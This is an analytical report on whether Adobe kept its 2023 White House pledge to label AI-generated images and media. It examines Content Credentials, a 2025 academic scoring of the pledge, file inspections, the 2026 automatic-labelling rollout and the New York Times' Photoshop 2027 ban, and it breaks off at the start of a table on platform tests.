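# Adobe's record on its White House pledge to label AI-generated content

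## What Adobe promised and the labelling system it relied on

Adobe is the American software company that makes Photoshop and created the PDF format. Since 2023 it has also offered Firefly, a family of generative AI models and an app that uses them to turn written prompts into images and video. On 12 September 2023 Adobe signed eight voluntary commitments on AI that the Biden administration had secured from industry. The fifth was to give people a way to tell whether a picture, recording or video came from an AI system. In 2025 researchers at Stanford, Brown and Harvard graded the signatories and gave Adobe full marks on that commitment, but its score across all eight was 36.7%.

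Adobe signed the White House AI commitments in the second round, which a White House fact sheet announced in September 2023, along with Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed in July. Congress had passed no significant AI law by September, and the Cyprus Mail described the commitments as a stopgap. Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* noted that they were not legally binding. The text sets no penalty for breaking them and appoints nobody to check compliance.

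### The wording of the provenance commitment

Under the fifth item of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies agree to develop and deploy mechanisms that let users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how someone made or edited it. A watermark is a visible or invisible signal placed in the image, sound or video itself. Adobe could therefore keep the pledge with provenance records alone, provided they were "robust", a term the commitments do not define. The pledge does not cover written text. It apparently also excludes real photographs altered with an AI tool, a large omission for the maker of Photoshop, because the clause covers content "created by" a company's systems.

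The duty covers publicly available systems "within scope" that a company introduces after developing its watermarking system. An opening paragraph says that where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the signatory's own current best. Taken literally, that excludes the Firefly models Adobe already offered when it signed. It may also exclude later models that are cheaper or faster but not more powerful. Nobody specified how to measure an image generator's overall power.

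The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which companies signed in July, words the provenance clause the same way but sets a different threshold. It covers only models at or beyond the industry frontier, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the example for images. A firm behind the frontier could have signed the July version and had no obligations for its models until it caught up. Under the September version, the duty applied to Adobe as soon as it next improved on its own models.

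Several smaller terms matter for judging Adobe later:

- Companies will develop tools or APIs (interfaces that other software can call) to determine whether a particular piece of content came from their own system. Adobe owed a checker for Adobe's output, which is a much easier thing to build than a general AI detector. The drafters did not specify who must have access to it.
- The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model. It need not identify the user.
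- Content that people can readily distinguish from reality is exempt, as is content designed to be recognisable as a company's AI output, such as an assistant's default voice. A Firefly cartoon arguably falls under this exemption, in which case a label on it goes beyond what Adobe promised.
- Companies will work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", towards a technical framework for telling AI-made content from content made by users.

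The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text does not specify a jurisdiction or who decides whether regulations meet that description. By August 2026, Adobe had told business customers in *Generative AI content transparency* that new laws required it to attach durable metadata to AI-generated content, and that they could not turn the feature off. If those laws cover substantially the same issues, the voluntary pledge's intended term has ended, and the period for judging Adobe runs from September 2023 to roughly the summer of 2026.

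The fact sheet went further than the signed text. In it, the White House told the public that the companies would develop technical mechanisms to "ensure that users know when content is AI-generated". This wording covers all kinds of content, regardless of how powerful the model is. "Ensure" is also much stronger than the signed text's "enable users to understand", which a label can satisfy if curious people can find it with the right tool, even if many users never see it. Any verdict on Adobe depends a good deal on which document is applied. The signed text is the fairer test of whether Adobe kept its word, because it sets out the terms the companies accepted, but the fact sheet is closer to what an ordinary reader would have taken the promise to be.

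### Adobe's head start

Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel at the time, presented the pledge as support for work already under way. Rao told Axios that Adobe had spent four years on responsible AI, including leading the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a membership group that promotes provenance labels. "I'm really excited to see the White House step in," Rao said, and added that such initiatives needed the momentum. A week later, in *Why AI?*, a piece for the software trade group BSA, Rao called the commitments "a strong foundation". Rao did not announce any new labelling work to Axios or in the BSA piece.

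Rao also used a blog post on signing day to argue for a federal law that would let creators seek damages from people who use AI to imitate them or their style for commercial gain (Meyer, 2023, *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*). Meyer observed that such a law would benefit Adobe and its peers, because creators would sue the impersonator rather than the company that sold the tool.

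Adobe announced the CAI with The New York Times Company and Twitter on 4 November 2019, three years and ten months before the pledge. *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) gave the aim as an industry standard for attribution, so that creators could identify themselves and audiences could learn how far someone had modified an image. The announcement does not mention AI. Adobe conceived the system for crediting creators and detecting manipulation, and only later used it to label AI output. The pledge did not prompt Adobe to create the system and could at most have affected how widely Adobe applied it.

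IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, distinguishes three names that people often use interchangeably. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the technical standard. The CAI promotes the standard and publishes free software for it. Content Credentials is the public name for the signed provenance record attached to a media file, which platforms can show with a small "cr" icon.

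Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the C2PA on 22 February 2021. According to C2PA (2021), it combined the technical work of the CAI and Project Origin, a Microsoft and BBC effort to address disinformation in news. The C2PA released its first full specification in January 2022, so Adobe had a published standard to build on some twenty months before it signed the White House pledge.

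Adobe still holds considerable positions in both organisations. Its *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises* describes the CAI as "Adobe-led", and the group now has more than 6,000 members, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. Andy Parsons, Adobe's Global Head of Content Authenticity, holds the company's seat on the C2PA steering committee. Adobe also chairs the C2PA's Technical Working Group, which drafts the specification, as its *Building Trust with Customers in the Age of AI* (2026) confirms. A message that Leonard Rosenthol, an Adobe scientist, sent to a web standards list suggests that he already held that chair the day after the C2PA's founding (Rosenthol, 2021). Clement Wolf, who works at Google, chairs the C2PA as a whole (C2PA, 2026).

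Adobe had done more to meet the clause on working with standards bodies before it signed than most signatories would do afterwards. The C2PA news archive shows that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, which all signed in July 2023, joined the steering committee only during 2024. Much of the documentation on Content Credentials comes from bodies in which Adobe holds office, which calls for some care with sources. This matters little for the basic mechanism, because the specification is public and *Content Credentials*, a January 2025 information sheet from the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and its partners, contains the same description.

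### How the label works on one Firefly image

When someone generates a picture from a prompt in Firefly, Adobe's software first assembles a set of statements about the file, called assertions. C2PA (2025) requires two of them in every record. One lists actions, in this case that the picture was newly created. The other is a "hard binding", which ties the record to this file with a hash, a short code that software computes from the file's data and that changes if the data changes. A further assertion marks the picture as AI-generated.

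According to Adobe, the automatic record for Firefly also includes the issuer (Adobe Inc.), the date, the application, the AI tool and, for text-to-image pictures made on the Firefly website, a thumbnail. Nothing in the record identifies the user. This almost exactly matches what the pledge describes, a service or model identifier without user information.

The software then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. A certificate links the key to Adobe's name, using the same technology browsers use to confirm that a bank's website is real. The software then embeds the signed bundle, called a Content Credential, in the image file.

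To read the record, a viewer can upload the lighthouse file to a free checking page or open it on a platform that supports the standard. The software recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one, verifies the signature, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted certificates. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the result is "trusted" if the record is intact and the signer is on the list, and "valid" if the record is intact but the signer may not be on the list. Otherwise, according to the guidance, the viewer may learn only that the file has no Content Credentials. The C2PA added its official trust list to the specification in January 2024, so that part of the check was unsettled when Adobe signed the pledge.

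As IPTC explains, the software extracts the information the creator or publisher put in the file and confirms that nobody has tampered with it. It does not examine the lighthouse image for signs of AI. The label is Adobe's signed statement about its own product, so it is good evidence when present, since Adobe knows what its model produced and has little motive to pass off a photograph as AI output. A viewer can conclude almost nothing from a missing label.

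### Edits, lost records and the backups

If the user crops the lighthouse picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new credential, with a new hash and signature, and keeps the Firefly record inside it as an "ingredient". If a program changes the picture but leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. If a program saves the picture without its metadata, the record is lost.

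A Firefly user ran into this last case within two months of the pledge. In *Question About Content Credentials in Adobe FireFly* (2023), a post on Adobe's forum, the user described generating a text effect and confirming on the checking page that it had credentials. After the user cropped the image and exported it as a PNG, the page found none. The user quoted Adobe's terms, which forbade customers to remove such metadata, and asked whether that ruled out editing Firefly images in graphic design software. This is one person's report, but it is consistent with the system's design. IPTC calls C2PA metadata "removable by design", on the grounds that many tools strip metadata for legitimate reasons and that forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and user control.

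Screenshots lose the record too, because a screenshot is a new file. Social platforms also routinely remove credentials when they resize or re-encode uploads. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* describes another gap. Someone who photographs an AI image with a C2PA-enabled camera gets a properly signed photograph with no mention of AI, because the camera cannot recognise what it is photographing.

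Watermarks and fingerprints are meant to repair this loss. An invisible watermark is embedded in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. It can hold very little data, so the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes storing only a short identifier and a pointer to a copy of the full record. Software that finds the watermark in a stripped copy of the lighthouse image can use it to fetch the credential.

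A fingerprint is a compact code computed from how the image looks. It is stored with the record and adds nothing to the picture. Software can compute the code again from a stray copy and search for a match, much as a music-matching service identifies a song from a short sample. The matches are approximate, and C2PA recommends that a person review any record the search returns.

Each method covers a weakness in another. A forger could copy the watermark from a Firefly picture onto a genuine news photograph, and the watermark would then lead viewers to a record for an AI image. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*, the fingerprint would reveal the forgery, because the photograph does not look like the picture on record. Adobe has released its own watermarking software, TrustMark, as open source. The full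 combination of signed record, watermark and fingerprint is called Durable Content Credentials, although C2PA's *Content Credentials* formally defines the term more loosely and requires only one of the two backups.

A watermark or fingerprint can recover a record only if somebody has kept a copy, and Adobe does not commit to keeping one for Firefly images. It says their credentials are attached to the file and "may be stored" in its public cloud, where its Inspect tool can recover them. The pledge does not define "robust", but C2PA, whose technical group Adobe chairs, now advises that "no single technique is sufficient on its own". By that standard, a Firefly image with only an embedded record has provenance, as Adobe promised, but that provenance is hard to call robust.

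## How the 2025 assessment reached 100%

The White House never specified what evidence would show that a company had kept its commitments, so anyone grading Adobe has to choose a standard. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) sets one and applies it to all 16 signatories. Jennifer Wang is at Brown, Kayla Huang at Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford.

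The 2025 assessment divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no test based on a passage of the signed text, which made 480 scores across all the companies. A company received a 1 if its public documents showed that it had done what the passage describes, and a 0 if they did not. A 0 can mean that the company did nothing, or that it did the work but published too little about it.

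### What counted as evidence

The researchers accepted only material that companies had published about themselves, such as blog posts, press releases, technical reports and product policies. They stopped collecting it on 31 December 2024. They excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis so that companies could control their own scores by deciding what to publish. This rule is reasonable for comparing 16 firms, but it meant that an independent test of Firefly images could not count for or against Adobe.

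The researchers first gathered the main documents by hand. They then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it returned. That start date suits a pledge made in 2023, but much of Adobe's work on provenance is older, which may be why some of the evidence cited for Adobe is weaker than other evidence that exists.

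Two of the four researchers scored all 480 pairs separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four then settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who each award a point about half the time, roughly the rate in the final scores, would agree on about half the pairs by chance. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and uneven documentation. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, rather than fixing them before they saw the evidence.

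The 2025 assessment used each company's flagship model at the end of 2024 for indicators that concerned a particular model. Adobe's was Firefly Image 3, an image generator announced that year. It fits the September 2023 text better than a Firefly model that was already on sale when Adobe signed.

### Adobe's 11 points

| Commitment | Adobe's points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | Nothing |
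| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Model-weight security | 0 of 3 | Nothing |
| Third-party reporting | 1 of 2 | A bug bounty that covers Firefly and Content Credentials |
| Provenance | 4 of 4 | Content Credentials, a checking tool and the CAI |
| Public reporting | 3 of 7 | Documents on Firefly's capabilities, limitations and prohibited uses |
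| Research on societal risks | 1 of 4 | Detection of known child sexual abuse material |
| Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | A programme to teach AI literacy and other digital skills |

Adobe scored zero on every indicator for red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws) and for the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Its total score was 11 out of 30, or 36.7%. In the final paper's list, four other companies had the same score and only Apple, at 13.3%, scored lower. The eight companies that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

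Excluding provenance, Adobe scored 7 out of 26 points, about 27%. The same calculation for all 16 companies gives an average of 46% or 47%, depending on the version of the scores. Judging by its published documents, Adobe did worse on the rest of the pledge than its perfect labelling score would suggest.

Some of the zeros reflect strict criteria. The researchers found that Adobe red-teams Firefly internally, but they withheld the point because Adobe did not make clear which risks it tested for, and they required coverage of misuse, societal risks and national security. They did not count Adobe's bug bounty as external red-teaming because they wanted an organised exercise devoted to it. Adobe received no credit for information sharing through the C2PA because, to the researchers' knowledge, its members share only information that is already public. Adobe's one point for information sharing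 went to all 16 signatories, because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the commitments were a poor fit for some signatories, citing the commitment to secure model weights for companies that mostly do not build models. That example does not apply to Adobe, which does build models. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced AI. Membership itself earned points for information sharing, and Adobe was not a member.

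The average across all companies differs between versions of the paper. Wang and colleagues posted a preprint on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. The abstract on the preprint's web page gives 53%, while the revised text gives 52%. The final paper, published on 15 October in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its body.

Most of the gap appears to come from Palantir. In one table in the revised preprint, Palantir has all three points for weight security, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models, but in another it has none. The first table totals 53.3% and the second 52.3%. Adobe has 36.7% in both tables and in the final paper, so the discrepancy does not affect its result.

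### The evidence for the four provenance points

The researchers cited a single document, a media alert dated 8 October 2024, for three of Adobe's four points. In it, Adobe (2024) announced Adobe Content Authenticity, a free web app that would let creators attach their names and social media accounts to their work and signal that they did not want AI companies to train on it. Adobe scheduled the public beta for the first quarter of 2025, after the researchers' cutoff. The only new product available on the day of the announcement was a test version of a Chrome extension for viewing credentials.

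To earn the audio point, a company had to develop and implement provenance or watermarking for audio made by its publicly available AI models. Wang and colleagues gave Adobe the point because creators could use the web app to sign images, audio and video in batches. But signing lets a musician claim credit for a recording, and it does not help a listener tell whether an AI model made some other recording. The app was also unavailable at the cutoff. On the evidence cited, Adobe did not meet the criterion.

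Adobe might have received the audio point anyway, because Firefly Image 3 is an image model and Amazon got the point on the grounds that its flagship, Nova, had no audio capability. Stability AI, whose flagship also generates images, got a 0 for audio, perhaps because it has other models that produce sound. The researchers treated three companies with image-making flagships in three different ways. If they had treated Adobe like Amazon, its score would still be 100%, but one of its four points would have been given by default because the test did not apply.

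**Images and video.** The criterion is the same, with "visual" in place of "audio", and the researchers again cite the web app. Here they add that Firefly supports Content Credentials, and Adobe's alert did describe that support as already in place. This is much better evidence because it concerns the AI product itself. The web app alone should not have been enough. Apple got a 0 on the same indicator because it had announced that it would label AI images but had not shown that it was doing so.

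"Supported" is still vague, because a reader of the alert cannot tell whether Firefly attached a credential to every file, only to some, or only when the user asked for one. Adobe's description of the automatic Firefly record would have been a stronger source. The criterion is also loose. It covers content created by "any of" a company's public models, so one labelled model might be enough to satisfy it.

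More seriously, the researchers kept the word "robust" in the indicator's title but set no test for it, so a record that disappears in a screenshot earns the same point as one backed by a watermark. In the alert, Adobe acknowledged that some social media platforms and websites do not retain credentials when people post files. It promised credentials that viewers could recover after a screenshot, but only for files signed with the new web app, not for Firefly's output.

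Companies had to develop tools to verify whether content was made with their own systems. The researchers credited Adobe with Verify, which determines whether a known source issued a Content Credential. This is narrower than the criterion, because Verify can identify a Firefly image only if its Content Credential is intact.

OpenAI and Amazon came closer to the wording. OpenAI had built a tool that estimates how likely it is that its DALL-E 3 model made an image, and Amazon had introduced an interface that detects the watermark of its Titan image generator. Both can work on files without metadata. The citation for Adobe is also wrong, because the alert describes Inspect, a tool planned for the unreleased web app, and does not mention Verify. Adobe probably still deserved some credit, because the public could already check files for credentials in 2023, as the Firefly user's forum post shows.

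**Work with industry.** The last indicator required companies to collaborate on a standard technical framework for authenticating content. Adobe earned the point for forming the CAI, which the researchers, citing a 2023 post by Rao, describe as a coalition of more than 1,500 members. Amazon and OpenAI earned the same point for their roles in the C2PA. This is the most secure of Adobe's four points, although the company's leading part in drafting the C2PA specification would have been stronger evidence.

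### Full marks for companies with nothing to label

Fourteen of the 16 companies scored 100% on provenance, and the average was 92.2%, the highest for any commitment. Wang and colleagues explain that many companies met the indicators "vacuously", because they do not develop audio or visual models. Eight companies received their perfect scores entirely this way: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Counting Amazon's point for audio, companies received at least 33 of the 59 provenance points for not developing the relevant kind of model.

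A 0 would have been unfair to companies that generate no images, since they cannot break a promise to label them. But the researchers could have left the indicators out of those companies' totals instead of awarding the points. This choice affects Adobe's ranking. Inflection also finished with 11 points, four of them default credits. Adobe had spent five years building a provenance system by the cutoff, but it ranked no higher overall than Inflection, which had nothing to label.

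Default credit also depended on how strictly the researchers applied the flagship rule. They gave Nvidia all four points because its flagship models do not generate audio or images. OpenAI's flagship was o1, a text reasoning model, but the researchers scored OpenAI on the watermarking and detection tools for its other products. OpenAI therefore faced a harder test than Nvidia, although both scored 100%.

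A fairer comparison for Adobe is with the eight signatories that the researchers count as developers of audio or visual models. The final paper gives their average as 83.9%, although the individual scores average 84.4%. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 100%. Stability AI scored 75%, missing only the audio point, and Apple scored 0%.

The six companies with full marks are the six on the C2PA's steering committee. Stability AI earned three points without a seat, by adding Content Credentials to its programming interface and working with the CAI. Using Content Credentials could satisfy both the visual indicator and the checking indicator, and helping to develop the standard satisfied the collaboration indicator. Adobe's perfect score is unsurprising, because it had helped design a system that could earn a company most of the available points under this rubric.

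### How much the score can bear

Wang and colleagues argue that yes-or-no scoring breaks broad promises into parts specific enough to decide, and that narrow criteria leave less room for subjective judgement. They concede that it may be reductive, but respond that others can combine many small tests into a finer measure or use the published evidence to score the companies differently. Publishing a justification for every score was a strength of the project, because readers could not otherwise have discovered that Adobe earned its audio point with a tool for signing one's own work.

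This defence works less well for provenance than for other commitments. More small tests give a finer measure only if some of them assess quality, and all four provenance indicators assess whether something exists: a labelling system for audio, one for images and video, a checker, and a collaboration. Amazon had stated that every image or video from Nova has a watermark, and OpenAI reported tamper-resistant watermarking. Adobe's evidence for Firefly was that it supported Content Credentials. All three companies scored 1 for visual content, so their totals don't reflect this difference.

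The 2025 assessment places much of the blame on the commitments themselves. It recommends that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that governments tailor them to what each company does. It also recommends making them publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months after signing on the action taken for each promise. Such a report could also help show whether the pledge changed a company's behaviour. The present scores cannot show this, which matters for Adobe because it founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) nearly four years before it signed.

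The 2025 assessment names eight companies that published or discussed how they met the commitments, and Adobe is not among them. It cites Anthropic's web page, which lists each promise beside the action taken, as a good example, but does not treat such accounts as proof. It rejects Meta's claim that publishing information about its models counted as sharing information with other companies. It also rejects Salesforce's claim to have met the commitment on third-party reporting through a bug bounty that did not clearly cover its AI systems.

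The 100% score is reasonable evidence that by the end of 2024 Adobe had a provenance system, supported it in Firefly and worked with others on a standard. Correcting the audio point would probably leave the total unchanged. But the score doesn't measure what proportion of Firefly files had credentials, or how often those credentials were still there when somebody else opened the file. To measure that, the researchers would have had to generate files and inspect them, but they used only documents.

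## What Adobe's products attach to AI-generated files

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Maastricht University researchers Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) generated images with 50 popular AI image generators and examined the files for signs of where they came from. The 2025 assessment did not include this kind of inspection. For Adobe, the researchers used the Firefly website with Firefly Image 3, which Wang and colleagues had treated as Adobe's flagship model.

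The researchers made at least two images with each generator on its default settings. One prompt was "A PhD student" and the other was for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator refused to depict Trump, they asked for a fake photograph of the river Maas flooding Maastricht instead. They then read each file's metadata, looked for C2PA records, ran detectors for invisible watermarks and checked the image for a visible label.

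Nineteen of the 50 generators used some machine-readable mark, but five of those marked only some of their images. Four generators put a visible AI label on every image, and another five did so only in the free version or let users choose. Only Firefly passed both tests in full, with a C2PA record in the file and a visible mark on the picture.

This is better evidence for Adobe than the media alert behind most of its 100% score, because the researchers examined real files. But a couple of images are too few to show how consistently Adobe labels its output. The researchers saved the files straight from the website and did not test whether the record survived editing or posting. They also did not test Photoshop, video or audio. They reported no invisible watermark in Firefly's images, but they ran dedicated detectors only for Google's watermark and an open-source one that Stability AI uses,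 so they could have missed one of Adobe's.

### Labels beyond Firefly

Firefly was also the product that Adobe labelled most thoroughly. In an early, undated help page, Adobe promised credentials showing AI use on everything made with Firefly, and wrote that its other apps would support this "in the future". By April 2026, according to Adobe's *Content Credentials overview*, credentials were automatic for all content generated on Firefly or through its APIs, which would include video and audio. In Photoshop, Lightroom, Premiere and the Adobe Stock image library, they were "available". The automatic AI label was therefore mainly a Firefly feature when Adobe signed the pledge, and apparently still was at the end of 2024.

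That changed in August 2026, when Adobe began attaching C2PA records automatically across Creative Cloud (its design, photo and video apps), Document Cloud (its PDF software), Firefly and its marketing products. The rollout covers images, video, audio and text. Adobe told business customers that work made with AI before the release has no automatic record, except files from the Firefly website and other apps that already attached one. It did not name those apps.

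Adobe says in its labelling FAQ that the record may include the application, the AI model, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated the whole file or only modified it. As with the earlier Firefly record, nothing on the list identifies the user. Adobe applies the rule to "Adobe apps" in general, so it presumably covers Express, a simplified design app that the FAQ does not name.

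| | Before August 2026 | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly images | Automatic record by late 2023 | Automatic record |
| Firefly video and audio | Automatic record by April 2026 | Automatic record |
| Generative tools in Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere | Optional record, automatic in some cases | Automatic record that users cannot turn off |
| Visible AI label | On Firefly images in the Maastricht test | Left to the user |
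| Invisible watermark | Promised for files signed in the web app | Not mentioned in Adobe's labelling guidance |

Adobe also offers other companies' models inside its apps, and the August rollout includes the "supported" ones. Credentials can follow a file from one company's tool to another's. Fast Company Middle East describes a user who restyles a photograph in ChatGPT and then turns it into a video in Firefly, with both steps recorded. If someone combines several images, Adobe says the new file gets its own record and keeps the history of each source. These features go further than the pledge, which concerned content from a company's own systems.

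Adobe has been less consistent about labels that people can see. It now says it does not automatically add visible AI labels, but the Maastricht researchers found one on Firefly's images in 2025. Adobe may have dropped the mark since then, or the mark may have applied only to the free access the researchers used. If Adobe dropped it, someone looking at a Firefly image now learns less than they would have in 2025, even though the file contains more information.

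Adobe's *Watermarks for Generative AI content FAQ*, last updated on 18 August 2026, directs customers to instructions for adding a visible watermark themselves in Photoshop, Lightroom, Acrobat and other software. Adobe says in the same FAQ that the industry is moving from relying on embedded metadata alone towards adding visible labels that consumers can recognise more easily, but Adobe has not made this change itself.

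### The web app and recoverable credentials

The web app that earned Adobe its audio point opened in public beta in late April 2025, as PetaPixel's *Why Photographers Should Care About the New Content Authenticity App* (2025) reported. Adobe had scheduled the beta for the first quarter of that year. At launch the app accepted only images, and Creative Bloq described video and audio support as "on the horizon". The app was still in beta in April 2026.

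Adobe had also promised that viewers could recover credentials from the app after someone took a screenshot. The technology for this exists. According to Adobe Research, its watermarks survive compression, resizing, cropping, screenshots and processing by social media platforms. In 2024 Shruti Agarwal, one of its scientists, demonstrated a watermark that could still be read after printing.

It is much less clear whether Adobe uses this technology on AI output. Adobe calls the metadata it has attached since August "durable", meaning that it should stay with a file moved between Adobe's apps and other platforms that support the standard. Durable Content Credentials, however, are supposed to survive even in software that does not support the standard. Adobe does not mention an invisible watermark in its labelling FAQ, watermark FAQ or guidance for business customers.

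Some evidence suggests that Adobe uses fingerprints. Adobe says on the early help page that its Inspect tool can find credentials published to its public cloud by searching for visually similar content. Rijsbosch and colleagues also report a "digital fingerprint" for four of the five generators that used C2PA, but they seem to mean the signed hash inside the record, which is lost if the record is removed.

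### The laws behind the August rollout

Adobe attributes the automatic labels to new transparency laws, naming the EU AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it as "artificially generated or manipulated". Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Photoshop 2027*, an article for an Austrian design site, that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Adobe therefore started labelling the output of its older tools up to four months before the EU required it.

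The Act demands more than the pledge did in several ways:

- It covers content that AI has manipulated as well as content that AI has created. Adobe's pledge probably left out real photographs altered in Photoshop.
- It applies to a company's existing systems, whereas the pledge covered only later and more powerful models. It also covers text.
- The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. The pledge asked for "robust" provenance but did not mention cost or technical limits, and nobody could enforce it. Under the Act, Rijsbosch and colleagues note, a company can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its annual global turnover.
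- Whoever deploys a system to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Rijsbosch and colleagues interpret this as requiring a visible label in the picture itself.

They doubt that metadata alone is robust enough for the Act, because people can easily remove it. If regulators agree, Adobe will have to add a watermark or another backup to its AI output, which would bring its products closer to the standard the C2PA itself recommends.

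China acted earlier, with rules in force since 1 September 2025 that require AI providers to put a label in the metadata of generated content, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (anoni.net community, 2026). Platforms must check for the label, and the rules prohibit anyone from maliciously removing it.

The timing suggests that legislation did more than the pledge to spread Adobe's labels. Adobe labelled Firefly's output from early on, but it took almost three years after signing the pledge to start automatically labelling generative edits across Creative Cloud, and it cites the new laws as the reason. Many of those edits, though, fall outside what it promised in 2023.

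### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

Adobe released Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0) on 10 November 2026. The new features Adobe lists include Relight, which adds up to three light sources to a picture, and a tool for adjusting AI-generated edits with sliders. Later that month The New York Times emailed its freelance photographers, telling them not to use the release, or any update to it, on assignments for the paper. Meaghan Looram, the director of photography, and Josh Haner, a deputy in the photo department, sent the email and described the ban as temporary.

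The editors warned that photographers might not notice when the new version was using AI, and that this "can result in metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated". The Verge, whose report Slashdot quoted in *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026), added that even older options such as automated selection might now count as AI. Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions when the report appeared on 24 November. In its FAQ, Adobe contradicts part of this account, saying that only generative tools trigger the label, not traditional AI features.

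The Times was one of the CAI's founding partners. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* that in 2021 the paper's research team built a prototype that traced a news photograph from the camera through Photoshop to publication. The ban was a precaution. Brinsa also notes that the email named no feature and that nobody has identified a Times photograph with a wrong label.

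Brinsa tested the new release by using Generative Fill, which adds AI-made content to a picture, and exporting the result. Every JPEG, PNG and WebP file contained the AI record, even with both credential settings at "None". Only a BMP file, an old format with nowhere to store the record, lacked it. Photoshop warned about the label only at export, after the edit. This is one person's test of one tool, but it supports Adobe's statement that users cannot turn the labels off.

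Going back to Photoshop 2026 satisfies the Times but does not reliably prevent labels. Januschewsky points out that automatic labelling began before version 28 and that the older release also has generative tools. In Lightroom, Adobe's photo-organising and editing app, a user found the AI label on photographs edited with Generative Remove even after switching Content Credentials off. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*, a moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was by design and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for small repairs.

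### Small edits and wholly generated images

The record Adobe attaches to a file can distinguish a photograph that someone modified with AI from a picture that AI generated entirely, although a platform may show the same label for both. But "modified" is a very broad category. It may cover both removing a drinks can from a pavement and adding a person to a crowd. Januschewsky objects that the label records the use of a tool but not how much the tool changed the picture.

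For a news organisation, though, labelling the drinks-can edit is arguably correct. News photographers may adjust exposure and colour, but they may not add or remove objects, and the Times says it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" its photographs. An editor would want to know that AI had filled in part of the pavement. The label is much less useful to a general reader, who may think it means the whole scene is invented.

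The stronger complaint is that photographers can make generative edits without realising it. Since October 2024 Photoshop's Remove tool has had three modes: generative AI on, generative AI off, and Auto, which lets the software choose for each area. The crop tool can also fill new space with AI-generated content if the user drags the frame beyond the edge of the picture. Brinsa defends the Times' decision because a photographer on deadline can check a version number in seconds but cannot always tell which edits used generative AI. The ban also rules out many tools that have nothing to do with AI.

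Adobe could reduce the confusion by publishing a complete list of the tools that trigger a label. Januschewsky looked for a list but could not find one, and could not establish whether Relight triggers a label. A list would also show how Adobe interprets Article 50, which exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the original. Some small repairs may need no label under EU law, so Adobe may be labelling more than that law requires.

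Some users report labels on work that they say involved no AI. In *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports* (2026), a June post on Adobe's forum, a user complained that Photoshop was marking every export as made with Firefly. Brinsa reports that a professional photographer wrote in November that Instagram had labelled clients' pictures as AI-generated although they came straight from camera files. If these accounts are accurate, an Adobe label is weaker evidence of AI use than the design of the system suggests. But a single imported element may have caused the whole file to be labelled, because Photoshop 2026 applies credentials automatically when someone places a fully AI-generated image in a document.

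## Whether the labels reach viewers, and what outside experts conclude

Adobe acknowledged in October 2024 that some platforms do not retain credentials. As remedies, it offered Durable Content Credentials, but only for files signed in its web app, and two tools for checking files, the Chrome extension and the Inspect tool.

To use the checking tools, a viewer has to doubt a picture, know that credentials exist and go looking for them. A Chrome extension can't check pictures in a social media app on a phone. Most people will learn that a picture is AI-generated only if the platform labels it. Journalists have tested how often platforms do this, but did not report separate results for files made with Adobe's tools.

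### Tests of the platforms

The Washington Post described the simplest test in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Its journalists made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file had a Content Credential, and posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran two larger audits on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It spent three weeks on the first, in 2025, and published the second in March 2026.

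| Test | Material | Result | Adobe files |
|---|---|---|---|
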